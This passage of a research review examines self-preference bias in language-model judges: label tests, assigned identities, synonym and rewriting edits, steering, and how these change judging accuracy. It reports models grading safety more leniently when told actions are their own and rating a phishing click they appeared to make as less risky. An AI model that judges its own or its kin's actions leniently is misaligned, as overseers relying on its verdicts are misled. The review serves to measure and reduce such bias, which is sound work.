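Changing the label moved the score by about 0.43 points, and a false label had as much effect as a true one. The real author made a difference of 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, as expected given that the researchers had matched the pairs for quality. The label effect was largest for dimensionality (0.57) and originality (0.53), and smaller for tellability (0.32) and coherence (0.29). Leaving out the two undiscerning judges raised the overall effect to 0.47.

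All ten judges scored selections higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label. Compared with the blind ratings, six judges raised their scores for "own" and lowered them for "other". Claude and DeepSeek only raised them for "own", GPT-5.5 only lowered them for "other", and Llama 4 Maverick lowered them under both labels, but more under "other". On average, the "own" label raised scores by 0.15 points and the "other" label lowered them by 0.28, so about two thirds of the label effect is a penalty for other models.

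That penalty may have nothing to do with self-preference. The blind prompt didn't mention that a language model had made the selection, and judges may rate stories lower when told a machine made them. A label such as "a human writer" would have tested this. The "own" label is also hard to interpret, because its prompt reminded the judge that it had picked these elements as the *most useful* for a story. A judge might give a high score to stay consistent with that choice, much as judges on the reading questions stick to an option they have already chosen.

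Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals to see whether the effect extends to real prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 had first rewritten all the proposals in one style. On a scale from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. Relative to the scale's length, the overall effect is less than a third as large as for the story elements. The drop in feasibility counts against the idea that judges just like whatever is theirs, although a judge that finds a proposal more novel may also expect it to be harder to carry out.

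### Changing who the judge is told it is

An experimenter can also relabel the judge instead of the text. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found almost by accident that this can change the judge's preferences. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o strongly associated the name "GPT" with good words and rival names with bad ones. The preference disappeared when they used OpenAI's programming interface. The website apparently opens each conversation with hidden instructions that identify the model as ChatGPT, while the programming interface doesn't.

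The researchers then added one line to the instructions that gave either the model's true identity or a rival's. The model had to put one of two names after each word in a list of good and bad words. The table gives the share of words it assigned in favor of its *true* name, where 0.5 means no preference.

| Model and rival | Told its true identity | Told it is the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 0.943 | 0.002 |
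| GPT-4o, against Claude | 0.912 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | 0.989 | 0.556 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | 0.895 | 0.118 |

Preference followed the assigned identity in three of the four comparisons, and in the fourth it fell to nearly even. It also followed an invented identity, "Kingo", which has no reputation. The line "You are not ChatGPT" didn't produce a preference for GPT, so mentioning the name isn't enough to create one. These scores exaggerate the strength of the preference, because a model that gives one name to all the good words and the other to all the bad ones has made a single choice. A score near 0 or 1 therefore shows that the choice is consistent rather than strong.

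The effects were much smaller on 7-point ratings of job candidates and software. When GPT-4o was assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it rated a medical chatbot's safety at 4.77 if GPT powered it and 4.61 if Gemini did. When it was assigned the identity of Gemini, the ratings were 4.57 for GPT and 5.12 for Gemini. In 20 of 24 such tests, the model gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched its assigned identity. Lehr and colleagues argue that this isn't role-playing, because telling the models to be neutral and unbiased hardly changed the results. I don't find this decisive, since a model can play ChatGPT and still try to be neutral.

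None of these experiments asked a model to judge its own writing, but they suggest a problem with the 2024 label test, in which the prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant that summarizes news. If GPT-4 didn't know that it was GPT-4, its preference for that name reflected the name's reputation. Researchers could settle this by combining the two methods, telling GPT-4 that it is Llama 2 and checking whether it then rates summaries under Llama 2's name more favorably.

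Anthropic came close to this combination in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). Claude models graded the safety of actions that the prompt attributed either to Claude or to another frontier model. A small Claude model that wasn't among the graders had produced all the actions, so no grader could recognize its own work. Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when told the actions were Claude's, especially if it was also reminded that it was Claude. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. These are a developer's tests of its own models, but they suggest that the label effect can be quite small in a strong judge.

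### What removing the names achieves

Leaving names out of the prompt takes no extra work, can't damage the answers and removes the label effect completely. The same is true of leaving out phrases like "your earlier answer", which are common when a model revises its own work. If the answers mention any models, the same applies to any line in the instructions that names the judge.

An answer's place in the conversation can also mark it as the judge's own. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* reports that models underestimate the risk of an action when the conversation makes it look as if they have just taken it. After the researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. A judge should therefore see its own answer in a fresh conversation, in the same position as the other answers.

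A judge can still infer who wrote a text when the author's name is hidden. The eight models that ranked answers to physicians' questions were not told who wrote each answer, but they still placed their own higher than the other judges did.

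## What the edits do to the accuracy of the evaluation

An edit that makes a judge choose its own wrong answers less often may also make it choose its own right answers less often. Most of the results on synonyms and paraphrases come from harmful cases, where every vote against the judge's own answer counts as an improvement. By that measure, a judge that always picked the rival's answer would be perfect, but if DeepSeek-V3 did this, it would be wrong in the 66% of pairs where its own answer was correct. Someone running an evaluation can't tell in advance which cases are harmful and has to edit the answers in all of them, so the relevant measure is the judge's accuracy over the whole set.

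### Adding up the two kinds of case

Among the pairs with exactly one correct answer, let h be the share of harmful cases and 1 − h the share of legitimate ones, where the judge's own answer is correct. If the edit raises the judge's accuracy by g points on the harmful cases and lowers it by l points on the legitimate ones, then

net change = h · g − (1 − h) · l.

For DeepSeek-V3, h is 0.34, so an edit leaves overall accuracy unchanged when g is 0.66 / 0.34, or about 1.94, times l. A hypothetical edit that raises the judge's accuracy by 4 points on the harmful cases and lowers it by 3 points on the legitimate ones would change its overall accuracy by 0.34 · 4 − 0.66 · 3, or −0.62 points. Someone who checked only the harmful cases would see an improvement even though the judge had become less accurate overall.

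Counting votes leads to the same conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own answer in 73 of every 100 pairs. Only 34 of its answers were wrong, so at most 34 of those votes were for a wrong answer. An edit that removed its self-votes at random would therefore remove more correct verdicts than wrong ones.

The value of h depends on the rivals as well as the judge. Each pair is a harmful case for the model that got the question wrong and a legitimate case for the model that got it right. If all the models in a group judge their own pairs, half of all cases are harmful, but the share is lower for strong models and higher for weak ones. The same edit can therefore make a weak judge more accurate and a strong judge less accurate, even if it shifts both judges' votes by the same amount.

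### Nine judges under synonym replacement

Mahbub and Feng also replaced two words in the judges' correct answers, which let them calculate the change in accuracy over both kinds of case.

| Judge | Change in overall accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +5.35 |
| Kimi-K2 | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +2.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.49 |
| Llama-4-Scout | +0.49 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.05 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | −0.26 |
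| Llama-4-Maverick | −1.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −2.80 |

Six judges improved and three got worse. The average change is +0.8 points, or +0.2 without Llama-3.1-8B.

Several of these changes are probably noise. The correlation between recognition and preference used 6,669 harmful comparisons by the first five judges. There were probably about as many legitimate ones, or roughly 2,700 comparisons per judge in total. If the edit changed the correctness of 10% of a judge's verdicts, the standard error of its net change would be about √(0.10/2,700), or 0.6 percentage points. By this rough estimate, the four changes of less than half a point could easily be zero, Llama-4-Maverick's decline is borderline, and the other three improvements and one decline are clear.

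Mahbub and Feng conclude that synonym replacement is a stable method that preserves legitimate self-preference. This fairly describes the average but not DeepSeek-V3. Even if DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on the harmful cases hadn't changed, its accuracy on the legitimate ones would have fallen by 4.2 points (2.80 / 0.66). If it gained 5 points on the harmful cases, it would have lost 6.8 on the legitimate ones.

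For the four judges with published figures on the harmful cases, we can also use the formula to calculate the change on the legitimate cases if we assume a value for h. The last two columns below are calculated this way.

| Judge | Harmful cases | Overall | Legitimate cases, if h = 1/3 | Legitimate cases, if h = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | +6.74 | −0.26 | −3.8 | −7.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +3.38 | +0.05 | −1.6 | −3.3 |
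| Kimi-K2 | +3.34 | +2.34 | +1.8 | +1.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | +3.15 | +2.33 | +1.9 | +1.5 |

Mistral-Small improved the most of the four on the harmful cases and still ended up slightly less accurate overall.

The results for Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS are harder to explain. Unless more than 70% of their pairs were harmful cases, these judges must have chosen their own wrong answers less often after the edit and their own *right* answers more often. If the edit hid authorship or damaged the answers, they should have chosen both less often. The exclusion of inconsistent verdicts may again be the reason. If the edit made the least stable verdicts inconsistent, accuracy could rise in both kinds of case. This could also explain part of the large gain for Llama-3.1-8B, since weaker judges give more inconsistent verdicts even before the edit.

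### Why a strong judge can lose the most

The edits reduced DeepSeek-V3's accuracy more than any other judge's, even though it seems like the judge that hiding authorship would help most. It was more accurate than Llama-4-Scout overall but less accurate than both Llama-4 models on the harmful cases.

Part of the reason is that most of its answers were right, so most of its pairs were legitimate cases. But this probably doesn't explain the whole loss. If the edit had lowered its self-votes by the same number of points in both kinds of case, each point would have lowered accuracy by only 0.66 − 0.34, or 0.32 points. A loss of 2.80 would then require self-votes to fall by almost 9 points, which is a lot for two synonyms. The edit may have had a larger effect on the correct answers, perhaps because an inexact word weakens a careful argument more.

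A strong judge's tendency to favor its own answers also carries some information about which answers are correct. If a model is right in two thirds of its disagreements with other models, the fact that it would give a particular answer is decent evidence for that answer. Removing the tendency can therefore reduce accuracy, even if the edit leaves the argument intact. A judge that favors itself too much would benefit from a weaker preference, but not necessarily from having none.

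Whether the loss matters depends on the purpose of the evaluation. On a leaderboard, wrong verdicts do less harm if they cancel out. Suppose that an edit removed exactly the 7 points by which DeepSeek-V3 overrated its own win rate, and also lowered its accuracy by 2.80 points. Then

0.34 · g + 0.66 · l = 7 and 0.34 · g − 0.66 · l = −2.80,

so g is about 6.2 and l about 7.4. This is a hypothetical split, but it shows that a judge could give itself exactly the right win rate while getting more individual pairs wrong. That might be acceptable for a leaderboard. It would be worse in training, where each verdict can reward or penalize a particular answer.

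### Comparing kinds of edit

Mahbub and Feng compared synonym replacement with three other edits: replacing four words, adding spelling errors, and rewriting the answer with Tarot, a method that Loiseau and colleagues published in 2025. Tarot uses a model trained to hide who wrote a text while keeping the text useful for a given task. They rate each edit by the ratio

(change in preference when the judge wrote the edited answer) / (change in preference when it wrote neither answer).

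They argue that a higher ratio makes an edit better at reducing self-preference, because it then affects judges mostly through authorship. Damage to the answer should lower the ratio. Spelling errors are a risk because any judge can notice them. Replacing four words instead of two should remove more of the author's style, but it also gives the editor twice as many chances to pick a poor synonym.

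The ratio helps rule out edits that clearly damage the text, but it isn't enough to choose between the rest. An edit that changes self-judging by 1 point and third-party judging by 0.2 has a ratio of 5, while one that changes them by 6 and 2 points has a ratio of 3. The first edit has the higher ratio but barely changes self-judging. The ratio also doesn't reflect whether the lost self-votes were for right or wrong answers, so an edit could have a high ratio and still make the judge less accurate.

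Calculating the ratio separately for the harmful and legitimate cases would help. In the harmful cases, a third party's verdict may be harder to change only because the third party knows the right answer. In the legitimate cases, the judge got the question right too. A high ratio in both would be better evidence that authorship matters.

Methods that change the judge instead of the answers can have the same problem on a larger scale. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tested activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it reads. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, chose between its own news summaries and GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models decided which summary was better. The best vectors reversed 97% of the judge's unjustified votes for itself, but they also reversed between 47% and 93% of its *justified* votes for itself.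 (Mahbub and Feng mistakenly cite these figures as 0.47% and 0.93%.) Fine-tuning the judge on preferred and rejected verdicts reversed only 49% of the unjustified votes, but just 11% of the justified ones. It also reversed 8% of the judge's correct votes for GPT-3.5, while the vector that reversed the fewest justified votes reversed half of them. If the three groups of votes were equal in size, fine-tuning would leave the judge more accurate than that vector would, although the vector would do better on the judge's votes for itself, with a net gain of 50 correct votes per 100 of each kind, against 38 for fine-tuning.

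### Checking that the content survives

An edit can also change accuracy by changing what an answer claims. Test cases can detect this in programs, but it is harder to check in ordinary prose, especially after a full rewrite.

Chen, Wang and colleagues took answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, before and after rewriting, and used a text-embedding model to turn each one into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They then plotted the answers in two dimensions using a method called t-SNE. The original and rewritten answers overlapped heavily on the plot, and the researchers conclude that the rewriting changed the style but hardly changed the meaning.

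This is weak evidence. The plot compares the two collections as wholes, not each answer with its original, so the clouds would overlap just as well if the rewriting had shuffled the answers among the questions. Embeddings can also miss small but important changes, such as a missing "not" or a wrong number. The answers came from the chat-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B, but the Llama scores the researchers quote for rewriting are for the versions without chat training, whose rougher answers may need more rewriting.

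A stricter test would measure the distance between each answer and its rewritten version, and compare it with the distance between two models' answers to the same question. For tasks with an answer key, another model could extract the final answer from both versions without seeing the question. Researchers should discard any pair whose final answers differ, as Mahbub and Feng did with programs whose output changed.

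Even a rewrite that preserves the content perfectly can only fix errors that style causes. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with math exams. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same score as an expert on 68% of solutions written by language models, but on only 38% of high-school students' solutions to the same problems. Two human graders agreed exactly on 82% of a sample of the students' work, so the scoring rules weren't too vague. The students' untidy presentation could have caused the lower agreement between Gemini and the expert.

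The researchers took 72 student answers that the judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard style while keeping their logic. The judge was still off by at least two points on 64 of them and gave the right score to only two. Even this small improvement may overstate the effect of rewriting, because the answers were chosen for their bad grades from the judge, and some scores would probably have improved if it had graded the originals again.

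Rewriting also did not make the students' reasoning more predictable. Mao and colleagues gave a smaller model the steps leading up to each part of an error and recorded the highest probability it assigned to any token of the next step. The average was 0.33 for errors by language models and 0.11 for errors by students. After rewriting, the students' average fell to 0.06, so the reasoning itself, rather than its wording, seems to have made their errors hard to predict.

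Students wrote these answers, so the experiment doesn't test self-preference. But it is relevant to whether a uniform style makes a judge fair. Tidier prose won't help much if the judge misinterprets an argument because the reasoning is unfamiliar.

### An order of checks

Someone choosing an edit could proceed as follows, starting with the cheapest steps:

1. Remove author names and phrases such as "your earlier answer", and put all the answers in the same plain formatting. Formatting matters whoever wrote the text. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, showed five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists and one in plain prose. Four judges strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, these four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and two human annotators 57%.

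2. Try the edit on questions with known answers, as close as possible to those in the real evaluation. Keep the pairs with exactly one correct answer, and check that the edit hasn't changed what any answer claims.

3. Measure the harmful and legitimate cases separately, then combine them using the h expected in the real evaluation, which may differ from the one in the test. Count a verdict that changes with the order of the answers as half right instead of dropping it, so that the edit can't improve the score by making difficult cases disappear. If the edit changes 10% of verdicts, it takes about 870 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point change in that kind.

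4. Give the same pairs to judges that wrote neither answer, and repeat the edit on proxy answers from other models. If these verdicts change as much as the judge's verdicts on its own answers, the edit is doing something other than hiding authorship.

5. Compare the result with a different judge, or a panel, on the unedited pairs. Mahbub and Feng recommend both keeping a model from judging its own answers and taking a majority vote of several decisive judges. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 84% of the time, a much larger gain than synonyms gave any of the nine judges. Real judges share many errors, so the actual gain will be smaller, and Soumik cites earlier work in which adding more judges made some biases worse. A replacement judge should come from a different model family, and it needs to be accurate on the legitimate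 cases too. On DeepSeek-V3's pairs, a weaker judge might catch more of its mistakes and still be wrong more often overall.
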